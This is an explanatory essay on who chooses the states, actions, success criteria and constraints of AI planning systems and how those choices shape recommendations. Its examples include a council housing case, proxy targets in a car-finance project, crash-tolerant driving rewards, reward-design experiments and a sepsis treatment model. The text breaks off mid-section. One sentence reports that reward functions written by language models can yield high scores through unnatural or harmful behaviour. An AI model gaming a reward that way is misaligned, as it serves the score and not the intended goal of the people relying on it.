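# Who sets the states, options and success criteria of AI planning systems, and how those choices limit what the systems can recommend

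## What a planning system is given before it computes

A planning system is software that compares possible actions, or sequences of actions, and recommends the one that best meets a stated goal. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) traces research on such systems to about 1966, when engineers wanted to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. Later systems listed in Nau's *Current Trends in Automated Planning* (2007) helped to control the Mars rovers, planned bending operations for sheet-metal machines, and won the 1997 world championship of computer bridge. Public bodies have used related methods to allocate donor organs, draw up school timetables and choose which taxpayers to audit.

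In Nau's account, a planner takes a description of a system, a starting situation and an objective, and produces either a plan (a sequence of actions) or a policy (a rule that gives an action for every state). While it computes, it usually receives no information about the system's actual state, so it relies on the formal description, which nearly always differs from the real system.

Before a planning system computes, people set its states, actions, predicted effects, success criterion, constraints and planning horizon. Together these make up the specification. Who makes these choices, and how far they settle the answer in advance, matters a good deal when the answer looks like a neutral finding to the organisation that receives it.

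### The parts of a specification

Aiello and Georgievski explain planning with the example of a person, a set of keys and a front door. The state space is the set of situations the system can tell apart. Here, three yes-or-no facts define eight states: whether the person is inside, whether they have the keys, and whether the door is locked. The action set is the list of things the system can recommend. It also has eight entries, including getting the keys, opening the door and leaving. The predicted effects specify how each action changes the state. For example, opening the door changes "inside, with keys, locked" to "inside, with keys, open", and the action is unavailable to someone without keys. The goal is to be outside with the keys. Starting from "inside, no keys, locked", a planner returns the plan "get keys, open door, leave". The model doesn't include a fire, a window or a flatmate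 with a spare key, so no plan can involve them.

Larger problems require the same choices, but their size pushes people to leave things out. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) describes an office robot that fetches mail and coffee and tidies a laboratory. The problem's six features, such as where the robot is, how tidy the lab is and whether mail is waiting, produce 400 possible states, and each further yes-or-no feature doubles that number. The number of possible actions can also become very large. Aiello and Georgievski calculate that a shipping firm with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations has 45 million possible versions of the single action "load". Analysts therefore often build a model by hand that ignores the features they consider irrelevant, or that uses one feature to summarise a wide class of situations. Whether a feature is irrelevant depends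 on what one is trying to achieve, so analysts must already have a view of the goal when they decide what to leave out.

Predicted effects are estimates. The office robot's attempt to move might succeed nine times in ten, and new mail arrives with probability 0.2 at each step, whatever the robot does. Many planning models add the Markov assumption that the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the next one. Boutilier and colleagues point out that this is a property of the model, not of the system it describes. For example, a patient's history influences the prediction only if somebody has included it in the state.

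The success criterion is the quantity by which the system ranks options. It is also called the objective or, in reinforcement learning (where a system improves by trial and error), the reward function. As LaValle writes in *Planning Algorithms* (2006), "In many applications, it is difficult to even formulate the right criterion". For the coffee robot, the criterion could be to guarantee that it reaches its goal, to maximise some overall score, or to reach the goal with sufficient probability while almost never ending up in a disastrous state. When the thing people care about is hard to measure, they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical video app that learns which clip to play next. Because enjoyment is difficult to measure, the app's reward is watch-time, which is easy to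 measure.

A constraint is a condition that rules out an option, no matter how well the option scores. The usual example is a spending limit, which the analyst takes as given but a finance committee may well have chosen the month before.

Finally, the horizon sets how far ahead the system considers consequences. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. If the horizon is too short, the car may learn to slam on the brakes just before a stop sign, which wears out the brakes and makes other drivers react defensively. If it is too long, the car may learn to drive well below the speed limit to save fuel or to prepare for a congested junction miles ahead. The car's designer has to decide which horizon is right, often without precedent.

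### How the system picks an action

Many planning problems fit one mathematical form, the Markov decision process. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by five elements, written (S, A, P, R, γ):

- S is the set of states.
- A is the set of actions.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
- R(s, a, s′) is the reward, a single number credited for that step.
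- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ.

The rule for the best action in state s is then:

π⋆(s) = the a in A that maximises Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ R(s, a, s′) + γ × V⋆(s′) ], where Σ adds up over every possible next state s′.

Here π⋆ is the optimal policy, and V⋆(s′) is the value of the next state, which is the expected total discounted reward from there if the system keeps choosing the best action. For each action on the list and each state it might lead to, the system adds the immediate reward to the state's discounted value and multiplies the result by the probability of reaching that state. It then sums these products for each action and picks the action with the highest total.

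The rule uses V⋆ to make choices, but V⋆ also depends on those choices. A standard method called value iteration approximates V⋆ without knowing the choices in advance. It starts with an arbitrary value for every state, recalculates each value with the formula above, and repeats until the values change by less than a chosen tolerance. Apart from that tolerance, its only inputs come from the specification.

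Like a horizon, the discount factor limits how much later outcomes count, and small differences in it matter. With monthly steps and γ at 0.95, a success two years away counts for 0.29 of a success today. At 0.99 it counts for 0.79. In reinforcement learning, the system learns from experience what its actions bring about, so people don't have to specify P, but they still have to supply the states, actions, rewards and discount factor. None of the five elements is specifically for constraints, but a modeller can add one by removing the forbidden action from the list of actions available in a given state, which Boutilier and colleagues call the feasible set.

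A problem with a single decision, rather than a sequence, can be written more simply as maximising f(x) over the allowed x, where x is the decision and f(x) is its score. The allowed x are those that satisfy every constraint. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) examines this form. This form became prominent during the Second World War, when mathematicians and economists in the United States and the Soviet Union looked for the best large-scale policies on limited budgets, for anything from wood production to the allocation of air forces.

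In both forms, the system searches for the highest total only over A or over the allowed x, so it cannot recommend an action outside that set, even with more computing power. The output also will not show that a better action is missing, because a missing action has no score.

A policy assigns actions to states, not to people. Two tenants with the same recorded features are therefore in the same state and get the same advice, even if they differ in ways that any housing officer would notice.

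"Optimal" means optimal for the environment as the designers specified it. Gilbert and colleagues argue that a system may find the best policy for that environment and still not serve the purpose of the whole activity. Their example is Twitter, whose users presumably do not go there to maximise their time on the site.

A better specification can remove some of the limits on what a planning system can recommend. A modeller can add actions and features, and a more detailed state often gives better predictions, though it requires more computation. But no amount of data can show that the success criterion is false, because it is not a prediction.

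### One council, three recommendations

In an invented example, a council can fund one of three homelessness programmes: shelter beds, flats, or rent support for tenants who have fallen behind. Its analysts estimate how many people each programme would help.

| Programme | Off the street at 30 days | Housed at two years | Housed at two years, if the model also represents tenants at risk of eviction |
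|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Flats | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Rent support | 0 | 0 | 70 |

The system recommends shelter if success means people off the street at 30 days, and flats if it means people housed at two years. Rent support is in the action set but scores zero both times, because it helps people who are not yet homeless and the states cover only people who already are. When the analysts add tenants at risk of eviction to the state space, rent support scores highest, at 70. The budget, the programmes and their real effects are the same in all three runs.

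Counting both dates does not solve the council's problem, because whoever sets their relative weight in effect chooses the programme. For people already homeless, the 30-day and two-year figures add up to 100 for shelter and 90 for flats, so shelter wins with equal weights. Discounting the two-year figure widens the gap. Flats win only if a person housed at two years counts for more than 1.25 times as much as a person off the street at 30 days.

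The action set can influence the recommendation just as much, but less visibly. Suppose the analysts represent tenants at risk but collect options only from the homelessness team, where nobody thinks of rent support. The system then recommends flats, at 60, and rent support's 70 appears nowhere in the results. Such choices can do harm here because no programme comes first under every specification the council could reasonably defend.

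The council also has to choose how to account for harm. With rent support left out again, the two-year count is still 20 people for shelter and 60 for flats, with one person to a flat. Suppose 45 of the 60 flats are outside the borough, far from the residents' relatives, schools and jobs. The council can treat this as a constraint and ban placements outside the borough. Flats then house 15 people, so shelter scores higher with 20. Or it can allow those placements and subtract half a point for each person who has to move away. Flats then score 60 − (45 × 0.5) = 37.5, which is higher than shelter's 20.

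A half-point penalty and a ban both account for the harm of displacement, but they lead to opposite recommendations. The half-point penalty means that two displaced people count as much as one person housed. The recommendation flips once the penalty passes about 0.89 of a point, and at one full point flats score 15, the same as under the ban. The housing data cannot determine how large the penalty should be. Unlike the ban, a penalty always allows displacement if the gain in people housed is large enough. The ban also treats a flat around the corner the same as one at the far edge of the borough.

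### Where the value judgements sit

Laufer and colleagues describe such choices more generally, finding value judgements in the modelling, measurement, computing and application steps of an optimisation. In modelling, somebody decides which goals count, how to weigh them against each other and what the decision-maker controls. A regulatory fine, for example, becomes a single dollar figure, without the bureaucratic deliberation that normally produces it. In measurement, analysts represent a bus by its capacity, route and fuel level. In computing, they may replace a hard problem with an easier one (a relaxation) or accept an answer close to the best (an approximation), and somebody has to decide that the result is close enough. In application, somebody concludes that the computed solution is the right course of action in the actual setting.

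From this they derive six problems that users of optimisation may neglect. The first is that values may be misspecified. A value may be left out, as when a shirt company minimises the cost of textiles and so moves its business to a factory with dangerous working conditions. A value may also be wrongly treated as a constraint rather than an objective. A developer who maximises profit but has to include a minimum number of rent-stabilised units will tend to build exactly the minimum, because a constraint gives no reason to exceed it. The opposite error is to make a value the sole objective, since a car that maximised only safety would never leave its parking space. In public transport, private operators may maximise profit subject to a required level of access for poor neighbourhoods, or a public agency may maximise access subject to a budget. Both arrangements contain the same two values,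 but they can produce vastly different levels of access.

Problems also arise when planners treat decisions that affect each other as separate. A transit authority does this if it decides how many lanes to reserve for car-pooling before it sets the tolls. Repeated decisions can cause similar problems over time, because each can affect the next. Predictive policing software sends officers to neighbourhoods where police have recorded crime before, and the software uses what they record there to make its next prediction.

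A third problem is that the mathematics usually represents one decision-maker, while organisations contain many people with different interests. Laufer and colleagues imagine a board deciding how to use a company's earnings. The board might pay dividends if it has no union representatives but devote more to wages if it does, and it could call either decision optimal.

Mislabelling and mismeasurement come fourth, with an empirical example from finance. Investors who applied a well-known method for choosing the best portfolio found that it did worse than human judgement, and worse than spreading money equally. The method favoured the assets with the largest estimation errors. This can happen whenever a system picks the highest of several uncertain numbers, because an overestimate is more likely than an underestimate to come first. In the council's case, a programme would have an advantage if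 its own enthusiasts supplied the figures.

The fifth problem is faulty solution steps, such as presenting the answer to a simplified problem as optimal without mentioning the simplification or without stating how far the answer might be from the true optimum. The last problem is the use of "optimal" as a justification. Swapping "minimise" for "maximise" turns the worst option into the optimal one. With a narrow enough set of allowed options and a suitable objective, any decision is the solution to some optimisation problem, so an organisation can make a decision first and then construct a problem that yields it.

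The argument is largely conceptual. Several of the examples are toy cases, and the paper does not estimate how often any of the six problems occurs. It also does not claim that the underlying choices are always harmful. A written objective can even help critics, because knowing that a social media company designs its features for engagement is enough to raise questions about its products. However, the shirt company's model looks the same whether or not its analysts knew about the factory's working conditions, so one cannot tell from the model alone whether an omission was careless or deliberate. One also has to know who made the choice and what they knew.

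### Who may make the choices

The obvious candidates for setting the states, options and success criteria are the sponsor, meaning the organisation or manager who commissions the system and will use its answer, and the modeller, meaning the person or team who turns the sponsor's problem into a specification. Their roles are rarely clearly separated. A sponsor who asks for "fewer people on the streets" has not given a deadline, so the modeller has to choose one. Both may well understand that control is at stake. Laufer and colleagues quote a 1989 article on why many financial institutions did not use portfolio optimisers. Its author thought the main reason was probably political. Laufer and colleagues add that managers did not want to cede decisions to quantitative analysts.

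A vendor may have fixed much of the specification before the sponsor gets involved. According to Nau, most planners in practical use are tailor-made for one domain, and the sheet-metal software comes bundled with the manufacturer's machines. A workshop that buys such a machine also adopts the choices made by whoever wrote the software. Domain experts, such as doctors or engineers, can supply the features and the predicted effects. In older control systems, as Gilbert and colleagues describe them, the experts also set the parameters of the policy themselves. In reinforcement learning an algorithm sets them, so experts can apply their judgement mainly through the specification.

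Because specifying rewards "often amounts to a decision of public policy", Gilbert and colleagues want trade regulators, standards bodies and civil society organisations to be able to examine what a system optimises. They propose the Reward Report, a document in which designers record what they chose and why, and which they keep up to date. The template in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has a field for the system's owner, who may be the designer, a larger agency or some combination of the two. Another field covers the goal, including the planning horizon and the reasons for preferring a data-driven approach to, say, a hand-designed rule. The proposal has no legal force of its own.

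The affected public is in the weakest position. The same template has a field for where users and stakeholders can find more information, which is useful but comes after the choices have been made. The council's tenants at risk of eviction would first have to find out that they were left out of the model, and they could not learn this from the recommendation in the minutes, flats for 60 people.

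## How practitioners write specifications: a car-finance project and two studies of reward design

Outsiders usually see a specification only when it is finished, if they see it at all. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe one that changed several times before a company abandoned it. One of them worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at the company, a large American e-commerce business they call DataVector, and conducted more than 50 interviews there. All the names in their account are pseudonyms.

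DataVector's subsidiary CarCorp collects the details of people who want to buy a car on credit but have a low credit score or a short credit history. Dealers buy these details, called leads, and contact the people. CarCorp wanted software to pick out the good leads. Such software depends on a target variable, the quantity a model learns to predict, which here would have served as the success criterion.

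### From a good lead to a credit score above 500

Brian, who managed technology projects at CarCorp, sponsored the project. He wanted to improve the quality of leads so that dealers would keep buying them, but the company had no agreed definition of quality. Some colleagues judged a lead by the person's salary, and others by whether the dealer had the desired car in stock. According to Ron, a business analyst, everyone on the business side at least agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and they narrowed this to whether the person could get finance.

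Dealers approve loans by different rules, so the business team and the data scientists defined a good lead as one that a particular dealer would finance. This created a matching problem, in which a model would predict which dealer was most likely to approve each person. The model needed to learn from dealers' past decisions. CarCorp had handled close to two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers reported whom they had approved, and they had little incentive to do so. The data scientists said matching was impossible with the available data and advised the business team to invest in collecting dealers' decisions. In the meantime, both teams looked for something they could predict with the data they had.

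The business team suggested using credit scores. CarCorp had approximate scores for about a tenth of its leads, and these improved its predictions of who would get finance. Machine learning might be able to estimate scores for the rest. The company could not look them up, because US law required each person's consent, and people had no reason to give it to a firm that made no lending decisions. Its existing scores came from affiliates and other agencies as overlapping ranges. For example, one affiliate might use 476 to 525 and another 451 to 500.

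While Alex, a data scientist, was trying to reconcile the ranges, the business analysts suggested a shortcut. According to market research and, to some extent, word of mouth, a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of approval. Alex could sort people into two classes, above and below 500, and ignore the finer differences. But the range from 476 to 525 contained people from both classes, and Alex's best models separated them only slightly better than chance. A colleague looked for outside data, starting with free sources. Tax statistics by postal area did not help. The credit bureau Experian sold richer data, but Alex could not tell whether it would help without buying it, and the team decided against the expense. The project stopped two months later.

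Passi and Barocas call the result a chain of proxies. The credit score stood in for a dealer's decision, which stood in for the person's ability to get finance, which stood in for the quality of the lead. By the end, Ron was explaining the failure in terms of credit scores and no longer mentioned how hard it was to define a good lead. He said that nearly all of CarCorp's applicants had poor credit, for a thousand different reasons, so a model could hardly tell which of them scored just above 500.

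The two formulations would have treated applicants differently. Under the matching version, a person with a score of 480 might still reach the dealer most willing to lend to similar applicants. Under the threshold version, CarCorp might never pass on that person's details, even if dealers had financed similar people before. Matching was not obviously fairer, because it would have reproduced any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions, whereas the threshold might have led dealers to consider people they had tended to turn away. The team did not explicitly debate these consequences. Applicants had no part in the discussions that Passi and Barocas describe, and the dealers' wishes were represented mostly by the business team's view of what would keep dealers as customers.

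This kind of fieldwork can establish who proposed each change and why, but not how often projects develop in the same way. Passi and Barocas chose this case because it showed the work of defining the problem especially clearly, though they observed similar dynamics in the company's other projects. CarCorp stopped before it had an adequate model, so the effects on applicants are inferred from the two formulations.

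### What data scientists trade away

Later interviews suggest that CarCorp was not unusual. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) asked 15 data scientists in education and healthcare how they had chosen their target variables. The participants wanted a target to be valid, meaning that it measured what they intended, but also predictable, simple, cheap enough to maintain and usable in other places. When these aims conflicted, they were often more flexible about validity than about accuracy. One participant went ahead with a project only if the model reached 0.7 on a standard measure of accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.5. It is harder to set a minimum for validity because it has no comparable single number.

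One researcher, for example, wanted to predict complications of diabetes and first tried heart disease. It was hard to predict, so the researcher switched to kidney function, which was closely related to measurements already in the data. The new model's predictions might therefore have added little to the information in its inputs. The researcher accepted this because the aim was to demonstrate a method, but would have been stricter with a model for use in a clinic.

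Sponsors and colleagues can also push a modeller away from a better measure. Another participant built a model that estimated students' engagement from several outcomes at once. Software engineers and product managers distrusted the model when its estimates contradicted their beliefs about new product features, so the participant went back to a single outcome that they regarded as hard data.

Teams do sometimes put validity first. One participant was developing a model to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease. It had good accuracy, but the participant realised that the training data covered only people who had already looked ill enough for a doctor to test them, while the clinic would have used the model on everyone. The team found no way round this and dropped the project. The interviews rely on people's own recollections, and Guerdan and colleagues recruited through their professional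 networks, so the interviews are better evidence of what kinds of compromise occur than of how often they occur.

The staff who will use a system may have yet another goal. *Tempo* (2025) summarises research on child-welfare workers who used a prediction tool to help screen reports of possible maltreatment. The workers were most concerned with immediate danger to the child, but the tool's designers had built it to predict longer-term risk from the available administrative data.

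*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) recommends that teams discuss goals, success criteria and risks with the people concerned before they look at any data. This might have brought the screeners' priorities into the design. It would have helped CarCorp less, because its teams began by discussing the goal and changed it only when they learned what the dealers had not recorded. A goal agreed at the start would at least have given them something to compare later versions with.

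### How many crashes a reward function accepts

A modeller who writes a reward function must choose numbers as well as targets. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on training simulated self-driving cars with reinforcement learning, and studied ten in detail. They developed eight checks for reward functions that can be done largely by reading the function and doing some arithmetic.

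Failing any of the first four checks means that the reward function has a fault:

- It rewards a way of driving instead of a result, without a guarantee that this leaves the best policy unchanged.
- It ranks a trip that everyone would call worse above a better one.
- It tolerates more risk than people would.
- It contains a loophole, such as paying a car for "progress" while it drives in circles.

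The other four checks are for warning signs. The reward may leave out something that matters, such as the passengers' comfort, or count the same thing twice, as when one penalty covers collisions and another covers repairs. The designers may have tuned the numbers by trial and error, or published an incomplete specification, which could mean they had not thought it through.

The first check concerns reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards for behaviour that the designer expects to help. It is tempting in driving because the system has little to learn from until the main result, a safe arrival, at the end of the trip. Thirteen of the 19 publications used it. One reward function penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably.

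For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well for half its route and then crashes. They assumed that any reasonable group of people would prefer the parked car. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those scored the crashing car higher. The table shows three of those seven, followed by one of the two that ranked the cars correctly.

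| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in CARLA, a widely used simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Motorway with overtaking | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The CARLA function gives one point for each metre travelled towards the destination. In Knox and colleagues' reconstruction, a car that covers 500 metres and then crashes gains 500 points for distance and 3 for its increase in speed. It loses 2 points for leaving its lane in the crash and 0.00002 for the complete destruction of the vehicle.

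The intersection function passes the second check, so the third check measures how much risk it allows. The function adds 1 point for reaching the other side, deducts 10 for a collision and deducts 0.01 for every 0.2-second step. Knox and colleagues assume a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, so it scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A car that crashes halfway, after 10 steps, scores −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. A car that waits until the 20-second time limit, or 100 steps, scores −1.

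Now let p be the share of trips that succeed, with all the others ending in a crash. The function is indifferent between driving and staying parked when the two have the same expected score:

−1 = p × 0.8 + (1 − p) × (−10.1)

This gives p = 9.1 ÷ 10.9, or about 0.835. The function therefore scores driving above waiting as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one crossing in six. At that break-even rate, the car completes about 5.06 crossings for each crash, plus the half-crossing that ends in the crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so driving scores the same as waiting when the car crashes about every 110 metres.

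A few successes are enough to outweigh a crash, even though the collision penalty is ten times the reward for success. Crossing safely scores only 1.8 points more than waiting. If everything else stayed the same, the penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 90,000 for the function to require 1,000 kilometres between collisions.

The other function that passed the second check allows about one crash per kilometre, the lowest rate among the nine. That is still about 2,000 times Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

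One practical argument for a low crash penalty is that a system crashes constantly when it has only begun to learn. If the penalty is too high, it may correctly learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but point out that designers can start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves. The final penalty should then reflect how much risk people accept, regardless of the system's current skill.

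These results come from research prototypes in simulators, one of them a racing game, and are not direct evidence about cars on public roads. Knox and colleagues also had to assume some speeds and route lengths. More importantly, a reward function that scores a crash above staying parked does not by itself produce a car that crashes, because it scores a safe arrival higher still. Many of the publications also judged their trained cars by other measures, such as how often they succeeded. The checks do show what the published reward functions imply when driving is risky, which their designers had apparently not worked out.

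The review also gives some evidence of how those numbers were chosen. Researchers described the process behind eight publications, and in every case they had adjusted the reward until the car learned to drive acceptably. Only one of the ten publications studied in detail gave a thorough account of its reward function, discount factor, stopping conditions and step length. For the other nine, Knox and colleagues had to write to the researchers, as would a pedestrians' group that wanted to object to the collision penalty. Knox and colleagues count pedestrians, residents and regulators among the people whose interests a driving reward should reflect, but they found no research on how to measure whether a reward reflects those interests.

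More recent work confirms that the choice of reward affects safety. In simulated dense traffic, *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) reports collision rates of about 62% with two simpler versions of a reward and 39% with a version that took fuller account of risk. Designers still choose the values by hand. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On those figures alone, three arrivals cancel out five collisions with pedestrians, although the full reward includes other terms, such as speed and progress.

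*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) fixes the score at −5 for any 3.2-second stretch that includes a collision. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) instead draws the main collision weight at random between 0 and 3 during training, which exposes the system to many possible trade-offs, though people still chose the limits of that range.

### Thirty experts and four numbers

Readers cannot tell from a published reward function whether its designers misjudged the numbers or had a difficult task. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave experts a task small enough for the researchers to compute the right answer. A simulated creature lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. In each of 200 steps it can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a one-in-ten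 chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger.

The participants had to supply a reward for each of four conditions: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. One correct answer, which follows directly from the goal, is 0 for the two hungry conditions and 1 for the other two. The 30 participants, most of them doctoral students, came from four American research universities, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. They had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best results.

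Sixteen of the 30 submitted rewards that failed to express the task. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each reward, so a weak learning algorithm cannot explain the failures. Most of the rewards worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 of the 30 worked when the two were in opposite corners.

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and set its reward to 1. Being both was worst, at −1, while being only hungry got 0.3 and being only thirsty −0.35. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink for ever, although the ranking seems sensible. A creature at the water collects 0.3 at almost every step. If it goes to the food, it can earn 1 point a step for about ten steps before thirst returns, but it must then walk back hungry and thirsty at −1 a step. The food and water are nine steps apart, so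 the walk back cancels nearly everything it has gained.

Most of the experts (83%) chose numbers this way, by asking how good each condition was in itself. But the system maximises the total reward, so a small reward it can collect indefinitely may be worth more than a large one that is hard to reach. Only about 30% of the participants mentioned this.

The second problem that Booth and colleagues examined comes from tuning the reward. A reward defines which behaviour is best, but it also supplies the signals a particular algorithm learns from. A designer who changes the numbers until the behaviour looks right cannot tell whether the reward now expresses the goal better or merely suits that algorithm.

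In one test, the same reward function led to a total of 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes with the DDQN algorithm, but only 107 with A2C. Booth and colleagues chose this example for its extreme difference. When they repeated the test 30 times, the gap narrowed but remained large, with averages of roughly 139,000 and 15,000 steps. They also ranked 107 reward functions by how well each worked with one algorithm, and the ranking was usually of little or no use for predicting the order with another. With a simpler algorithm and 5,196 reward functions, changing only the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 had a similar effect on the rankings.

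A team that tunes a reward to one algorithm may therefore believe that it has captured the goal, and then find that the system fails after a routine change of software. It may also conclude that its algorithm is better than a rival when it has tested both only on a reward tuned to its own. Booth and colleagues recommend that designers write two rewards, one that states the task and one that helps the system learn, and judge the results by the first.

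Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layouts, 15 had overfitted by the researchers' definition, meaning that one of their earlier rewards did much better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This figure needs some care because the researchers replaced each participant's algorithm and settings for this test. The bonus depended on performance with the participant's own algorithm and settings, so participants had no reason to look for a reward that worked with others. This problem does not affect the finding that 16 rewards failed to express the task.

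Errors are easy to identify in a toy task, but its failure rate may differ from that of practical work. The participants had only an hour and many were students, which could have raised the rate, but they also had just four numbers to set and an undisputed goal, which could have lowered it. CarCorp's teams had no agreed measure of a good lead to test their proxies against. Experts also use trial and error outside the laboratory task; in a separate survey of 24 experts by Booth and colleagues, 92% had used it for their most recent reward function. Language models can now do some of this work, but *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found that the rewards they write can also produce high scores through unnatural or even harmful behaviour.

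*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score to give designers better feedback. It assumes that a practitioner writes the reward with help from an expert in the task, who may be unable to write one but can say which of two attempts is better. The score measures how often the reward ranks a pair of attempts the same way as the expert. If there are no ties, it is the number of matching pairs minus the number of mismatched pairs, divided by the total. For example, 12 matches out of 15 pairs give (12 − 3) ÷ 15 = 0.6. In a study with 11 practitioners, who chose between ready-made rewards for the hungry creature, access to the score raised the rate of good choices by 41%.

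Writing a reward is harder than choosing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), Muslimani, Du and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land on a pad. Six could see the alignment score and five could not. Systems trained on the rewards from the group with the score landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other group. The groups were very small and results varied widely within them, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it, so it saved little work.

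The expert in the Lunar Lander study was one of the researchers, who watched 148 pairs of video clips and picked the better landing in each. A high score therefore meant agreement with that one person. At CarCorp, some staff judged a lead by salary and others by the cars in stock, so somebody would first have had to decide whose preferences to use.

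## Sepsis treatment: what an AI model of intensive care could see and prescribe

Sepsis is a life-threatening failure of the organs caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors have to treat the infection, usually with antibiotics, and keep enough blood flowing to the organs, mainly with intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional order, in which doctors choose a target blood pressure, give fluid until it brings no further improvement, and start a vasopressor if the patient is still in shock. Doctors still disagree about the target and the balance between fluid and vasopressors.

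Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, tried to learn the best treatment from hospital records, because nobody can compute it for a patient the way Booth and colleagues could compute the right answer for their creature on a grid. Their system, the AI Clinician, recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor every four hours. They built it from 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 units elsewhere in the United States.

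### 750 kinds of patient and 25 treatments

The researchers described each patient by 48 variables, including age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and treatment already received. They summarised these in four-hour steps, for up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. A clustering algorithm then grouped similar descriptions into 750 states. Two more states represented death and discharge. With more than 1,000 states, many would have contained too few patients to learn from.

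The model is a Markov decision process, so all patients in a group get the same recommendation, and a patient's earlier history affects it only as far as the 48 variables reflect that history. The system also cannot use information missing from the records, such as how ill the patient looks.

The system can make recommendations only about fluid and vasopressors. For each, it can recommend no treatment or one of four dose ranges, which the researchers set so that each contained a quarter of the doses doctors had given. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor make 25 combinations. The lowest range of fluid was 1 to 50 millilitres in four hours, and the highest was anything above 530.

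The system therefore cannot recommend an antibiotic, a procedure to control the source of the infection or support for a failing kidney. Komorowski and colleagues explain that including all these treatments would have required a much larger dataset. The system also cannot choose between vasopressors, because the researchers converted the doses of five drugs into equivalent doses of one, norepinephrine.

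The actions also leave out timing within each four-hour step. An action consists of the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose over the four hours, so a litre given in ten minutes and a litre given over four hours are the same action. The system therefore cannot recommend fluid now and a vasopressor in an hour if the blood pressure stays low.

The researchers further narrowed the options by excluding transitions they had seen fewer than five times, which left only treatments that doctors had given fairly often to similar patients. This is a sensible precaution when nobody knows what a rare treatment would do, but it also prevents the system from recommending a good treatment that the Boston doctors hardly ever used.

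The success criterion was survival. A patient's record ended with a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, and there were no other rewards or penalties. The reward did not account for disability, pain or a patient's own view of how much treatment is worth having, so a survivor who returned to work and one who needed permanent care both scored +100.

The researchers also removed patients whose doctors appeared to have withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to maximise survival and including their decisions would have distorted the recommendations. This left the model with few examples in which the aim of treatment had changed, and none of its 25 actions represents reconsidering that aim.

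The records from outside Boston did not show which patients were alive after 90 days, so the researchers used death in hospital as the criterion instead. Like CarCorp's data scientists, they had to choose a criterion they could measure with the data they had.

The discount factor was 0.99 per step. A full 72-hour record had 18 steps, and a reward 18 steps away counted for 83% as much as an immediate one, so late deaths mattered nearly as much as early ones.

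### A policy computed and tested on past patients

To predict the effect of a treatment, the researchers counted how often patients had moved from one state to another after it. If, say, 3 out of 10 patients given a treatment in one state had then moved to a second state, the model gave that move a probability of 0.3. The researchers used 80% of the Boston admissions, which averaged about 14 steps each. That makes roughly 197,000 steps for 18,750 combinations of state and action, or about ten per combination. Because doctors favour a few treatments in any situation, many combinations must have had far fewer.

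Policy iteration, a method similar to value iteration, then found the best policy for this model. It starts with a random policy and keeps switching each state to the treatment with the highest value until the policy stops changing. The researchers built 500 models from different samples of patients and tested them on the remaining Boston patients. They used the lower end of a 95% confidence interval as a cautious estimate of each model's value, and kept the model with the highest estimate.

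Trying out an unproven policy on patients would have been dangerous, so they estimated its value from past records. Their method, weighted importance sampling, averages the outcomes of past patients, but gives more weight to those whose treatment resembled the policy's recommendations. Each patient's weight is the product, over all steps, of:

(probability that the policy gives the treatment the patient received) ÷ (probability that doctors give it)

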